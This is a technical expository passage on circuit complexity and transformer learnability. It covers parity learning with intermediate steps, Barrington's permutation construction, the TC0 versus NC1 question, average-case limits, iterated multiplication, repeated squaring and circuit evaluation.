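A model that writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, has an easier task at each step. The next token depends only on the previous one and a single new bit. Its sensitivity is at most two, however long the string. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded for any machine with a finite number of states, and they trained a model to write out the running parities. Its sharpness was low even at around 300 bits, ten times the longest strings in their single-pass experiments. (How short such a chain can be is a separate question.)

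A flatter solution should also generalise better from limited data. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, use this idea to bound the error of an idealised learner. This learner fits its training data perfectly and finds parameters no larger and no sharper than those of a transformer they construct by hand. For full parity, the bound grows linearly with string length if the model writes out the running parities, but exponentially if it answers in a single pass.

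Both results are upper bounds, so the second doesn't prove that single-pass learning fails. The assumption about the learner is also strong, although the models in the experiments had parameters about 100 times smaller than the hand-built transformer's, and their solutions were about 100 times less sharp. The fully mathematical version of the bound is very loose. For a sum of ten two-bit parities over 20 bits, it becomes informative only at about 2 billion training examples. Replacing one term with a measured value reduces this to 8,192.

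Their experiments used weighted sums of parities, each over a small group of bits. The gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with group size. Training converged only for groups of up to five bits, and groups of five took many times longer than smaller ones. These models had two layers, one attention head and no layer normalization, which may explain why they failed at much smaller sizes than the models that learned 30-bit parity.

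### Finding out which bits count

Many learning results concern a different task, *k-parity*, in which only k of the d input bits affect the answer and the model must learn which ones from examples. In full parity, all d bits count, so the model does not have to find the relevant ones.

The two tasks can be hard for different reasons. If k is small and fixed, the sensitivity is only k, and transformers learn such functions well. If k is a sizeable fraction of d, there are a huge number of candidate sets. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose 32 bits out of 64. The parities of two different sets agree on exactly half of all strings, so a model that has identified 31 of the 32 bits scores no better than chance. The gradient then contains almost no information about the right set, and a little noise hides it. This argument depends on there being many candidate sets, so it doesn't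 apply to full parity, which has only one.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) makes the argument precise for training on a finite set of examples. With exponentially many examples, no gradient-based method can learn k-parity from the final answers in a polynomial number of steps, at least for some pattern of tiny errors in the gradients. With polynomially many examples, the result rules out only methods that take a small polynomial number of steps. The difficulty is in learning from averaged gradients. The examples contain enough information, since Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, can find the right bits from a number of examples proportional to d.

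Supervising the partial results removes the obstacle. Kim and Suzuki arrange the k relevant bits in a binary tree and combine values in pairs until they reach the final answer. This gives k − 1 partial parities, each depending on only two earlier values. For 64 bits and k = 32, the model has at most 4,371 pairs to choose from at each step, and only the right pair's product matches the supervised value in every example. Kim and Suzuki prove that with slightly more than d² examples, a one-layer transformer learns any k-parity in a single gradient update. During training, the model reads the correct partial parities instead of its own, which is called teacher forcing.

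The model's attention depends only on positions, and its feed-forward network is designed to turn the average of two attended bits into their parity, so the model only has to learn which positions to attend to.

Their experiments used 100,000 strings of 64 bits and compared four ways of training. These are the results for k = 32. Always outputting 0 gives a loss of 0.5 on the final answer.

| What the loss covers | What the model reads back in training | Result |
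|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Its own outputs | Stuck at 0.5 almost from the start |
| All partial parities | Its own outputs | Partial results improve, then training becomes unstable; final answer never better than 0.5 |
| All partial parities | The correct partial parities | Solved |
| All partial parities | Its own outputs, with a filter that blocks steps built on uninformative results | Solved, one level of the tree after another |

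The first row is the most relevant to depth. Kim and Suzuki applied that model to its own output 31 times, which gave it enough successive steps to compute the whole tree. It still failed, and using several layers instead of repeated passes didn't help. The second row shows that supervision alone isn't enough either, because an early error spoils every result that depends on it.

Intermediate tokens also reduce the number of examples a model needs. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) reports that Wen et al., in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024), showed that a one-layer transformer learns k-parity from far fewer examples when it is trained on the intermediate steps.

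### Moving the steps back into a single pass

If intermediate tokens help mainly because they make the solution easier to find, a model might not need them once it has found the solution. Huang and colleagues tested this with a curriculum that removes the partial parities in stages. They used 30-bit strings with k = 16 and a four-layer transformer, with one layer for each level of the tree. At first, the model receives all the partial parities. The next stage replaces the eight at the lowest level with zeros, so the model has to compute them internally. Later stages zero out the next four and then the next two. By the end, the model receives only the input bits and zeroed positions, and it gives the answer in one forward pass. It reached 100% validation accuracy, and attention in each layer had concentrated on the two values that each partial parity combines.

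Huang and colleagues also prove that the method works in general, with log₂ k layers and log₂ k training stages, whereas an earlier curriculum that removed one token at a time needed k − 1 stages. Their model gets more help than an ordinary transformer, because they fix in advance which layer computes which level of the tree and restrict attention so that each level reads only the levels below it. The result shows that a forward pass can carry out the computation that intermediate tokens made learnable, but not that standard training would find the same solution.

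Failure on parity is therefore evidence of a learning problem rather than too little depth, unless the model has only one layer or the input is too long for its precision. A 12-layer transformer that fails on 40-bit strings already has more than enough layers, since two can express the answer. For a task to be one that fixed-depth transformers may be unable to express, the order of its steps has to matter in a way that counting can't capture.

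## Why is composing permutations of five objects believed to be hard?

When someone shuffles three or four cups, the order of the moves matters, but a constant-depth circuit can still find the final arrangement by counting. With five cups, no known circuit of constant depth and polynomial size works for lists of moves of every length. The difference comes from group theory, and in the 1980s David Barrington expressed it in terms of circuits.

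### Groups that counting can handle

A *group* is a set of operations in which performing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set, called their product. One operation, the identity, changes nothing, and every operation has an inverse that reverses it. The *word problem* of a group is to find the product of a list of its elements. The cup puzzle is a word problem for S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. The 60 permutations made from an even number of swaps form a smaller group, A5. S3 and S4 are the groups of all permutations of three and four objects, with 6 and 24 elements.

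Addition modulo 60 is also a group, written Z60, and works like the minute hand of a clock. Moving the hand forward by 45 minutes and then by 30 leaves it 15 minutes ahead of where it started. The order of the moves doesn't affect the result, so the group is *commutative*. A threshold circuit solves its word problem in constant depth by adding all the numbers and taking the remainder. Parity is the same problem modulo 2.

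S3 isn't commutative, but counting still works. Let a swap exchange the cups in positions 1 and 2, and let a rotation move every cup one place to the right and the last cup to the front. These two operations generate all six permutations. A swap followed by a rotation to the right has the same effect as a rotation to the left followed by a swap. We can therefore move all the rotations to the front of a list if we reverse each rotation that has an odd number of swaps before it.

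| Step | Operation | Swaps so far | Corrected rotation | Row of cups afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | A B C |
| 1 | Rotate | 0 | +1 | C A B |
| 2 | Swap | 1 | | A C B |
| 3 | Rotate | 1 | −1 | B A C |
| 4 | Swap | 2 | | A B C |
| 5 | Swap | 3 | | B A C |
| 6 | Rotate | 3 | −1 | C B A |

The corrected rotations add up to −1, and the number of swaps is odd. Rotating A B C once to the left gives B C A, and one swap then gives C B A, which matches the last line. A circuit can compute this without the intermediate rows by counting the swaps before every rotation in parallel and then adding up the corrected rotations. Two rounds of counting are enough for a list of any length.

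Four cups need one more stage than three. There are three ways to divide four positions into two pairs: 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23. Every permutation of the positions also permutes these three pairings, so a circuit can first track the pairings with the method for three cups. The only permutations that leave all three pairings in place are the identity and the three double swaps, such as exchanging 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. These four permutations commute, so the circuit can find the answer with a last round of counting and similar corrections.

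A group is *solvable* if a fixed number of commutative stages takes it apart completely. Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, proved that the word problem of any solvable group reduces to counting modulo the number of elements in the group. At each stage, he writes the i-th element of the list as a^(eᵢ)nᵢ. The element a drives the counter for this stage, and nᵢ belongs to a smaller group N that is left for later. If bᵢ stands for a^(e₁ + … + eᵢ), the product of k elements equals

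(b₁n₁b₁⁻¹)(b₂n₂b₂⁻¹) … (bₖnₖbₖ⁻¹)bₖ.

Each bᵢ depends only on a count, so a circuit can compute all of them in parallel. Each bracket lies in N, so what remains is a word problem for a smaller group. In the three-cup example, a is the swap, N contains the rotations, and the brackets reverse a rotation or leave it unchanged. The number of stages depends on the group, not the length of the list, so the depth stays constant.

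The *commutator* of two elements a and b is the product aba⁻¹b⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when a and b commute. A group is solvable if repeatedly replacing it with the group generated by its commutators eventually leaves only the identity. S4 shrinks from 24 elements to 12, then to 4, then to 1, so it is solvable. S5 is not solvable. It shrinks from 120 elements to the 60 of A5 and then stops, because the commutators of A5 generate all of A5.

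Five is the smallest number of objects for which this happens. In cycle notation, (123) moves the object in position 1 to position 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. The cycles (123) and (145) share exactly one object, so such a pair requires five objects. With products read from left to right, their commutator is (153). This is also a cycle of three objects, so one can take commutators of commutators indefinitely without ever being left with only the identity.

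### Turning a formula into a list of permutations

Barrington was studying programs with very little memory. They have a fixed number of states, however long the input, but may have many instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and changes the state in one of two ways, depending on the bit. Other researchers had conjectured that no such program of polynomial length could decide whether most of its input bits are 1. Barrington illustrates their intuition with a chimpanzee that knows a few symbols, sees one black or white square at a time and follows written instructions. If it can't count, it seems unable to tell which colour is more common.

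He refuted the conjecture with programs that have only five states and whose instructions all permute those states. For any input, such a program is a list of permutations of five objects. He showed that every circuit of depth d whose gates take at most two inputs has an equivalent program of at most 4^d instructions. The product of the program's permutations is the identity if the circuit outputs 0, and otherwise a fixed *five-cycle*, a permutation that moves all five objects around in a single cycle.

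The construction builds the program gate by gate:

1. For a single input bit, one instruction is enough. It applies a five-cycle if the bit is 1 and the identity if it is 0.
2. To replace the five-cycle σ with another five-cycle τ, choose a permutation θ such that θσθ⁻¹ = τ. One always exists. Then replace every permutation p in the program with θpθ⁻¹. Neighbouring copies of θ⁻¹ and θ cancel, so only the outermost two affect the product. The length doesn't change.
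3. For NOT, multiply both permutations in the last instruction by σ⁻¹. The product is now the identity when the original output was 1, and σ⁻¹ when it was 0. The length again stays the same.
4. For AND, take a program that yields a or the identity and a second program that yields b or the identity. Run both, then run versions of them that yield a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ instead. If both conditions hold, the product is the commutator aba⁻¹b⁻¹. If only the first holds, it is aa⁻¹, the identity. If only the second holds, it is bb⁻¹, which is also the identity.
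5. An OR gate is an AND gate with NOT applied to its inputs and its output.

The commutator used for AND has to be another five-cycle so that the next gate can use it. Barrington gives the example a = (12345) and b = (13542). The table shows where an object from each starting position moves as the four factors are applied from left to right.

| Starting position | After (12345) | After (13542) | After the inverse of (12345) | After the inverse of (13542) |
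|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Position 1 goes to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 back to 1, so the commutator is the five-cycle (13254). (Applying the factors from right to left gives a different five-cycle, (14352), which would serve equally well.)

An AND gate uses each of its two programs twice, so every level of the circuit multiplies the length by at most four, and a circuit of depth d gives a length of at most 4^d. In an NC1 circuit, d is at most a constant times log n, so 4^d is polynomial in n. For example, a circuit of depth 10 on 1,024 bits becomes a list of at most 1,048,576 permutations, which is 1,024 squared.

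Any problem in NC1 therefore reduces to composing permutations of five objects. The reduction is very weak because it only looks up one of two permutations for each instruction. The word problem is itself in NC1, because the permutations can be multiplied in pairs up a tree, so it is NC1-complete. Barrington extended the proof to every non-solvable group. *Bounded-width polynomial-size branching programs recognize exactly those languages in NC^1* (1989) is the journal version of the main theorem. *The Power Word Problem in Graph Products* (2022) gives the modern form of the general result, that the word problem of every finite group is in NC1 and is NC1-complete if the group is non-solvable.

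The result carries over to the cup puzzle, in which every step is a single swap. All the permutations in the construction can be even, and any even permutation of five objects is a sequence of exactly four swaps, with pairs of identical swaps added where fewer would do. Asking about only one cup doesn't make the worst case easier. If the final five-cycle is (13254), the cup that starts in position 1 ends in position 3 when the circuit outputs 1 and in position 1 when it outputs 0.

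The same construction fails in S3, where every commutator is a rotation. Two rotations always commute, so an AND of two ANDs always yields the identity. A program can still add one input bit at a time, but each addition more than doubles its length. Barrington proved that with three objects, a program for the AND of n bits must have length at least proportional to 2^n if its product must be one of two fixed permutations. With five objects, a balanced tree of AND gates needs only about n² permutations, or 256 for 16 bits.

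### Why a proof is still far off

The claim that composing permutations of five objects is hard depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. If the two classes were equal, the TC0 limit on transformers would not prevent them from composing these permutations.

Proving the classes different requires showing that no polynomial number of gates is enough at any constant depth. Known lower bounds are far weaker. In the 1990s, Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Michael Saks proved that threshold circuits of depth d need about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of n bits, with c about 2.41. Ignoring constant factors, a million bits would require 1.5 million wires at depth 4, but only about 1% more than a million at depth 8.

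*Amplifying Lower Bounds by Means of Self-Reducibility* (Allender and Koucký, 2008) showed that a bound much weaker than superpolynomial would be enough. The argument applies to problems that one can solve by solving shorter instances of the same problem. Permutation composition has this property because one can cut a list into blocks, multiply out each block and then multiply the results.

Suppose a constant-depth circuit could compose n permutations with n³ wires. It would need 10^18 wires for a million permutations. Splitting the list into 1,000 blocks of 1,000, composing each block, and then composing the results takes 10^9 wires per block, or about 10^12 in total, and doubles the depth. Blocks of 100 reduce the total to about 10^10 and triple the depth. Smaller blocks can bring the exponent as close to 1 as one likes, with a greater depth that still does not depend on n for any chosen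 exponent.

Such a problem therefore has polynomial-size TC0 circuits only if it also has TC0 circuits with n^(1 + ε) wires for every ε above 0. Proving that permutation composition needs n^1.01 wires at every constant depth would separate TC0 from NC1. Later work weakened this requirement by letting the exponent approach 1 as the depth increases, as it does in the known bound for parity. A lower bound of n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires at depth d for certain NC1-complete problems would suffice if c were close enough to 1, but the parity bound has c = 2.41, which is too large.

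The same argument can explain why nobody has closed the remaining gap, even though it looks small. Any proof of the slightly stronger bound would also prove the full conjecture, so it must be at least as hard to find. One well-known obstacle, the "natural proofs" barrier, explains why many standard techniques can't prove superpolynomial lower bounds, but Allender and Koucký showed that it doesn't rule out a bound of this kind.

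### Random lists and the best possible guess

The conjecture concerns only the worst case, so a shallow circuit might fail on only a small fraction of lists. Benchmarks usually draw their lists at random, so it matters how often a shallow circuit can be right on a random list.

A shallow circuit can do better than blind guessing on random lists from S5. Every permutation has a *sign*, which is even or odd depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. A product is odd exactly when an odd number of its factors are odd, so the circuit can find the product's sign by counting. This rules out half of the 120 possible answers and raises the chance of guessing correctly from 1 in 120 to 1 in 60. In the cup puzzle, the number of swaps alone determines the sign, so 1 in 60 is the right baseline for a guess at the whole row.

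In A5 every permutation is even, so the sign gives no information. If TC0 ≠ NC1, as is usually conjectured, no other shortcut exists. This follows from a result in cryptography. *Shielding circuits with groups* (Miles and Viola, 2014) proves, under the same conjecture, that for every constant k there are infinitely many lengths t at which TC0 circuits with size at most t^k and at most k log t output bits can't distinguish a random list of t elements of A5 from a random list whose product is some fixed element. For every choice of the fixed element, the statistical distance between a circuit's outputs in the two cases, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, is at most t^(−k).

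*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a limit on accuracy. If a circuit output the correct product with probability 1/60 + δ, then for at least one element α, the test "is the output α?" would separate lists with product α from unrestricted lists by at least δ. A circuit of this kind therefore can't beat 1/60 by more than t^(−k). The same reasoning limits accuracy in predicting a single object's final position to about one in five.

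The proof depends on disguising a list g₁, …, gₙ by choosing random elements h₀, …, hₙ of the group and replacing each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. In the product, neighbouring factors hᵢ and hᵢ⁻¹ cancel, which leaves h₀⁻¹(g₁ … gₙ)hₙ. The disguised list is uniformly random whatever the original was, and anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original product from the new one. Miles (2013), in *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC^1*, credits this property of group products to Joe Kilian's work from 1988.

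A constant-depth circuit that is right on two thirds of random lists could be used to build one that is right on every list. The new circuit would run the original on many randomly disguised copies of a list, undo the disguise in each answer and take the most common result. The copies run in parallel, so the depth would stay constant.

When accuracy is barely above 1/60, the most common answer may be wrong, because the circuit may make one particular error more often than it answers correctly. He and colleagues instead compare the whole distribution of answers with the circuit's known pattern of errors. The disguise spreads each error evenly over permutations of the same type. They prove that in A5 such a pattern fits only one candidate for the product unless the pattern is almost flat, and a flat pattern means an accuracy of 1/60. The proof uses the fact that A5 is *simple*, meaning that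 no shortcut like the sign divides it into stages. In S5, the pattern can be flat over the even permutations alone, which corresponds to getting the sign right and picking at random among the permutations with that sign.

The standard conjecture implies these limits only for infinitely many list lengths. To extend them to all sufficiently long lists, He and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that every family of TC0 circuits fails on some list from A5 at every sufficiently large length. At constant precision, where a forward pass stays inside AC0, the limit needs no conjecture. Miles and Viola prove unconditionally that AC0 circuits also fail on random lists from A5, even with a few added gates for parity, majority or any other function that depends only on the number of ones.

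A hardness result in statistics also relies on A5. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019) describes a problem of guessing the label at the root of a tree. NC1 circuits can solve it, but if TC0 ≠ NC1, no TC0 circuit can beat random guessing by a constant margin.

These results all keep the number of objects fixed. Stephen Cook and Pierre McKenzie showed in the 1980s that composition becomes complete for L if the number of objects grows with the length of the list. Miles proved a matching average-case result for lists of t even permutations of t objects. If NC1 ≠ L, not even circuits of depth proportional to log t can distinguish random lists whose product is the identity from random lists with any other fixed product.

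### Three degrees of seriality

He and colleagues use these differences to grade tasks. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the highest accuracy that any circuit of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach on inputs from a given distribution. The limits on depth and size rule out circuits that store every answer. A transformer's forward pass corresponds to a circuit of this kind, so the ceiling also limits the accuracy of a transformer that answers in a single pass, regardless of its training.

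| Group | Elements | Accuracy of guessing | Accuracy from one commutative stage, then guessing | Ceiling on long random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 60 | 1/60 | 1 | 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1/4 | 1 |
| S5 | 120 | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1/60, if the conjecture holds |
| A5 | 60 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/60, if the conjecture holds |

Each element of A4 × Z5 pairs an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5. The group is solvable but not commutative. Counting first narrows the product to four possibilities, and a second stage finds the right one. He and colleagues credit a 1988 paper by Barrington and Denis Thérien for the result that solvable groups have a ceiling of 1. The two solvable groups are good experimental controls because they have as many elements as A5, so random guessing succeeds equally often.

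Li, Liu and colleagues call a task *inherently serial* if no shallow circuit is right on every input. A task is *average-case serial* if every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed share of sufficiently long inputs. It is *maximally serial* if no shallow circuit beats guessing by more than a negligible amount on sufficiently long inputs. Under the conjecture, random lists from A5 are maximally serial, while random lists from S5 are only average-case serial, because a shallow circuit is wrong on about 59 in 60 of them but still twice as accurate as guessing.

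These degrees depend on numerical precision as well as on the task. Parity isn't serial in any of the three senses at log precision, but it is maximally serial at constant precision. Johan Håstad proved, without relying on any conjecture, that an AC0 circuit's advantage over a coin flip in computing the parity of random bits shrinks almost exponentially with the length of the string.

The distribution of inputs matters just as much. He and colleagues consider lists from A5 in which at most three entries differ from the identity. A threshold circuit can count the non-identity entries up to each position, use these counts to pick out the first, second and third such entry, and look up their product in a table. This takes constant depth however long the list is, and it works for any fixed number of non-identity entries. If lists like these make up all but a share of 2^(−n) of the inputs, a shallow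 circuit can reach an accuracy of at least 1 − 2^(−n). Under the conjecture, the task is still inherently serial, because no shallow circuit solves every possible list.

The number of non-identity permutations in a benchmark's lists therefore matters more than the total length. If each entry in a list of 1,000 has a 0.2% chance of being a non-identity permutation, the list contains only two on average, and a model can find and combine them without tracking a state through 1,000 steps. If half of the entries are identities, the task stays hard, because deleting them still leaves a random list about half as long.

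## Are repeated multiplication and circuit evaluation harder still?

Composing permutations is one case of *iterated multiplication*, the problem of finding the product of n elements. Immerman and Landau, in *The Complexity of Iterated Multiplication*, define the problem for any *monoid*, a set with an associative product and an identity. Its elements, unlike those of a group, need not have inverses. Multiplying adjacent pairs in a tree takes about log₂ n rounds, whatever the elements are. The elements determine how much work each round takes and whether a shortcut can replace the rounds.

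| Elements | Difficulty of multiplying n of them |
|---|---|
| Integers of n bits | In TC0 |
| Permutations of five objects | Complete for NC1 |
| 3 × 3 matrices with entries modulo 2 | Complete for NC1 |
| 3 × 3 matrices of integers | Between NC1 and L |
| Permutations of n objects | Complete for L |
| n × n Boolean matrices | Complete for NL |
| n × n matrices of integers | Complete for DET |

DET contains the problems that reduce to computing the determinant of an integer matrix. NL is part of it.

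### Integers, permutations and matrices

The product of n integers with n bits each can have n² bits, but a threshold circuit can compute it in constant depth. The circuit takes the remainder of every integer modulo each of the first n² primes, multiplies the remainders for each prime separately, and reconstructs the product from the results.

Modulo a single prime, multiplication can be done by adding exponents. Modulo 7, the powers 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every remainder except 0 is a power of 3. To find 12 × 25 × 31 modulo 7, the circuit takes the remainders 5, 4 and 3 and looks up their exponents, 5, 4 and 1. The exponents add up to 10. Since the powers repeat every six steps, 3¹⁰ equals 3⁴, which is 4. The full product, 9,300, also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7.

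Immerman and Landau credit this method to Paul Beame, Stephen Cook and James Hoover, and the observation that it works with threshold gates to John Reif. The circuits contain large built-in tables, and at first the only known procedure for printing them took polynomial time, so nobody could show that the problem was even in L. Later work resolved this with circuits that a much simpler procedure can describe. In *Corrigendum to “Uniform constant-depth threshold circuits for division and iterated multiplication”*, Hesse, Allender and Barrington (2014) retract part of a corollary from their 2002 paper, but the paper's main theorem stands.

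Matrices don't generally commute, so adding exponents doesn't work. The invertible 3 × 3 matrices with entries modulo 2 form a non-solvable group of 168 elements, and multiplying a list of them is as hard as the cup puzzle. The problem is at least as hard with integer entries, because the last binary digits of the entries follow the rules for matrices modulo 2. It isn't much harder, because a machine can still solve it in logarithmic memory. The machine works through the list modulo one small prime, storing only nine remainders of about log n bits each, then repeats this for each small prime and reconstructs the entries. The exact class for integer matrices of fixed size is GapNC1, which consists of the functions that polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth can compute by adding, subtracting and multiplying integers.

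Composing a list of permutations becomes complete for L when the number of objects grows with the list, as Cook and McKenzie showed in 1987. A machine tracking one of a million cups only has to remember the cup's current position, which takes 20 bits, and its own place in the list. Conversely, a machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many states, and one can rewrite its program so that every step is reversible. Each step then permutes the states, so running the machine means composing permutations.

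A permutation of n objects corresponds to an n × n matrix of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and column. Boolean matrices can have any number of ones, and their product uses OR for addition and AND for multiplication. An entry of the product is 1 if some chain of ones connects its row to its column through all the matrices in turn. A machine following such a chain may find several ones in a row and must guess which to take, so the problem captures NL. Powers of a single Boolean matrix describe which points of a network can reach which others. With integer arithmetic, each entry of the product counts the chains.

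Immerman and Landau prove the completeness results for very weak reductions, in which each bit of the translated instance is either fixed or depends on a single bit of the original. None of these problems is serial in the classical sense, because threshold gates can multiply two integer matrices in constant depth. Even the hardest problem in the table takes only 10 rounds of pairwise multiplication for 1,024 matrices.

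### Two long numbers are easy to multiply and hard to learn

Multiplying two n-bit numbers is in TC0. The school method makes a shifted copy of one number for each 1 in the other and adds the copies, and threshold circuits can add n numbers in constant depth. Even so, transformers often fail to learn multiplication with ordinary training.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 80,800 examples of multiplying two four-digit numbers. The models wrote the product one digit at a time, starting with the ones digit, so each digit took one forward pass.

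| Training | Layers | Products with every digit right |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | 2 | Under 1% |
| Questions and answers only | 12 | Under 1% |
| Written calculation, removed in stages | 2 | 100% |
| Questions and answers, plus a loss on running totals | 2 | 99% |

With ordinary training, the two-layer model got about 81% of the individual digits right, and continuing to 60 passes through the data didn't improve this. It quickly learned the first digit of the product and the last two, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between.

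The middle digits depend on more of the input. In 8,331 × 5,015, four products contribute directly to the fourth digit from the right: 1 × 5, 3 × 0, 3 × 1 and 8 × 5. They add up to 48, and the carry of 1 from the right makes the running total 49, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. For the last row of the table, Bai and colleagues trained two attention heads to predict these running totals. For the third row, they first included the whole calculation in the training text and then removed eight tokens of it at each stage, much like the curriculum for parity.

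They also found that, in the model trained in stages, the first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions, and the second layer collects the ones needed for the next digit. Two layers are therefore enough for four-digit numbers, and the 12-layer model failed because of its training. Bai and colleagues cite a much larger model, with 2 billion parameters, that did better under ordinary training, reaching 95%.

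Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to the need to combine distant digits. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that this need comes from writing the numbers as a string. Wei puts the products of all pairs of bits in a two-dimensional grid, where values and carries move only between neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the update rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. Applying the rule repeatedly gave the right answer for every pair of numbers tested, at lengths up to 4,096 bits. Transformers learned to predict a single update perfectly, but failed beyond the training lengths when applying it repeatedly.

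The small network started with all the partial products in its grid, received the parity of each cell as a separate input, and was trained on the correct next state after each update. The experiment therefore shows that long multiplication can be done in simple local steps, but not that a network can discover those steps from the answers alone. The network also used 4,106 successive updates for 4,096 bits, although a threshold circuit can multiply in constant depth.

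### Repeated squaring

Repeated squaring starts with a number r, then squares it and takes the remainder modulo N, T times in a row. The result is r^(2^T) modulo N. Without the modulus, the problem would amount to multiplying 2^T copies of r, or about 10^30 copies for 100 squarings, so the constant-depth circuits for iterated multiplication don't help.

In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used repeated squaring to build a *time-lock puzzle*, which locks a message for a chosen length of time. In the puzzle, N is the product of two large secret primes, p and q. Anyone who knows the primes can first reduce the exponent 2^T modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). If N has 2,048 bits, the reduced exponent has at most 2,048 bits, so about 2,048 squarings and some extra multiplications can replace a billion squarings. Everyone else apparently has to perform all the squarings in order, unless they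 can find the primes.

The time-lock assumption, as Li, Liu and colleagues state it, is that even polynomially many processors can't bring the time for repeated squaring much below T steps, given certain conditions on N and r. If this holds when T grows polynomially with the number of bits in N, repeated squaring is serial in the classical sense. The assumption is riskier than the belief that circuit evaluation is serial, because nobody has proved repeated squaring complete for P. A fast parallel method for it could exist even if P contains inherently sequential problems.

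Li, Liu and colleagues also use repeated squaring as a benchmark, but with a prime below 1,000 as the modulus. The prompt gives the prime and the starting number, followed by one token for each squaring. They concede that this version doesn't exactly meet the conditions of the assumption. The bounded modulus puts the task in TC0, because it allows only a limited number of remainders, so the sequence must eventually start repeating a cycle.

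For example, these are the remainders modulo 23 when r is 5.

| Squarings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 5 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 18 | 2 |

The eleventh squaring gives 2 again, so the sequence repeats every 10 steps from the first squaring on. The result then depends only on the last digit of the number of squarings, so 1,000,003 squarings give 16, the same as 3 squarings.

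For every prime below 1,000, the repetition begins after at most eight squarings, and the cycle contains fewer than 500 remainders. A table of fixed size can therefore hold the sequences for all 168 primes and all starting numbers. A circuit can count the squaring tokens, reduce the count modulo the cycle length and look up the answer, all in constant depth for any number of squarings. A plain table would have millions of entries, so a model may fail to learn the task, but that failure wouldn't be evidence that the task needs many successive steps.

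Counting is enough because every step is the same operation. The cup puzzle also has a limited number of states, but each step can be a different swap, so the number of steps doesn't determine the result.

To meet the time-lock assumption, a benchmark would need a modulus that has two secret prime factors and grows with the number of squarings. Each step would then require multiplying two long numbers, which models often fail to learn. Before interpreting a failure, an experimenter would have to check that the model could do a single squaring.

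### Evaluating a circuit

In the *circuit value problem*, the input describes a Boolean circuit and the values of its inputs, and the task is to find the value of its last gate. This circuit is separate from any circuit used to solve the problem. The following example has three inputs, x = 1, y = 0 and z = 1, and five gates.

| Gate | Operation | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x AND y | 1 AND 0 | 0 |
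| 2 | NOT gate 1 | NOT 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Gate 2 AND z | 1 AND 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Gate 1 OR gate 3 | 0 OR 1 | 1 |
| 5 | NOT gate 4 | NOT 1 | 0 |

The output is 0. Each gate after the first uses the value of the gate before it, so this circuit has depth 5. In the benchmark version by Li, Liu and colleagues, four tokens describe each gate: its type, the numbers of the two gates that feed it, and its own number. Each gate appears after the gates that feed it.

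A computer can evaluate the gates in order, so the problem is in P. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that it is also complete for P. One can translate any polynomial-time computation into a circuit as follows:

1. Write the run of a simple sequential machine as a grid. Each row shows the machine's memory at one moment, including which cell it is reading and what internal state it is in.
2. In one step, the machine can change only the cell it is reading and then move to a neighbouring cell. The content of each cell therefore depends on just three cells in the row above: the same cell and its two neighbours.
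3. Build a small circuit that computes a cell from those three. The same circuit works everywhere in the grid.
4. Put a copy of it at every cell in every row, connect the copies, and add a few gates that check whether the final row contains the answer "yes".

A run of t steps uses at most about t memory cells, so the full circuit needs about t² copies of one small circuit, or a million for 1,000 steps. The translation takes very little computation because it only repeats the small circuit in a regular pattern, without running the machine. So if circuit evaluation were highly parallelizable, every problem in P would be too.

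Local rules alone don't make a computation serial. Rule 110 updates a row of cells, using eight rules to set each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. It can carry out any computation, so Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue that predicting it requires simulating every step. Wei's grid also follows local rules, but threshold circuits can find the product without simulating its steps.

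The tree used for permutations doesn't work for circuits in general. Using it would mean treating each layer of gates as an operation on the row of values below it, and combining neighbouring layers before those values are known. A row of w values has 2^w possible states, so a table for the combined operation needs 2^w entries, which is 8 for three values and about 10^30 for 100. If the circuits get longer but not wider, the tables stay small, and evaluating the circuits is in NC1.

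### Formulas

A *formula* is a circuit in which every gate feeds at most one other gate, like the nested expression NOT ((x AND y) OR z). Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating formulas is in NC1, so researchers believe it is much easier than evaluating circuits. The problem is also complete for NC1.

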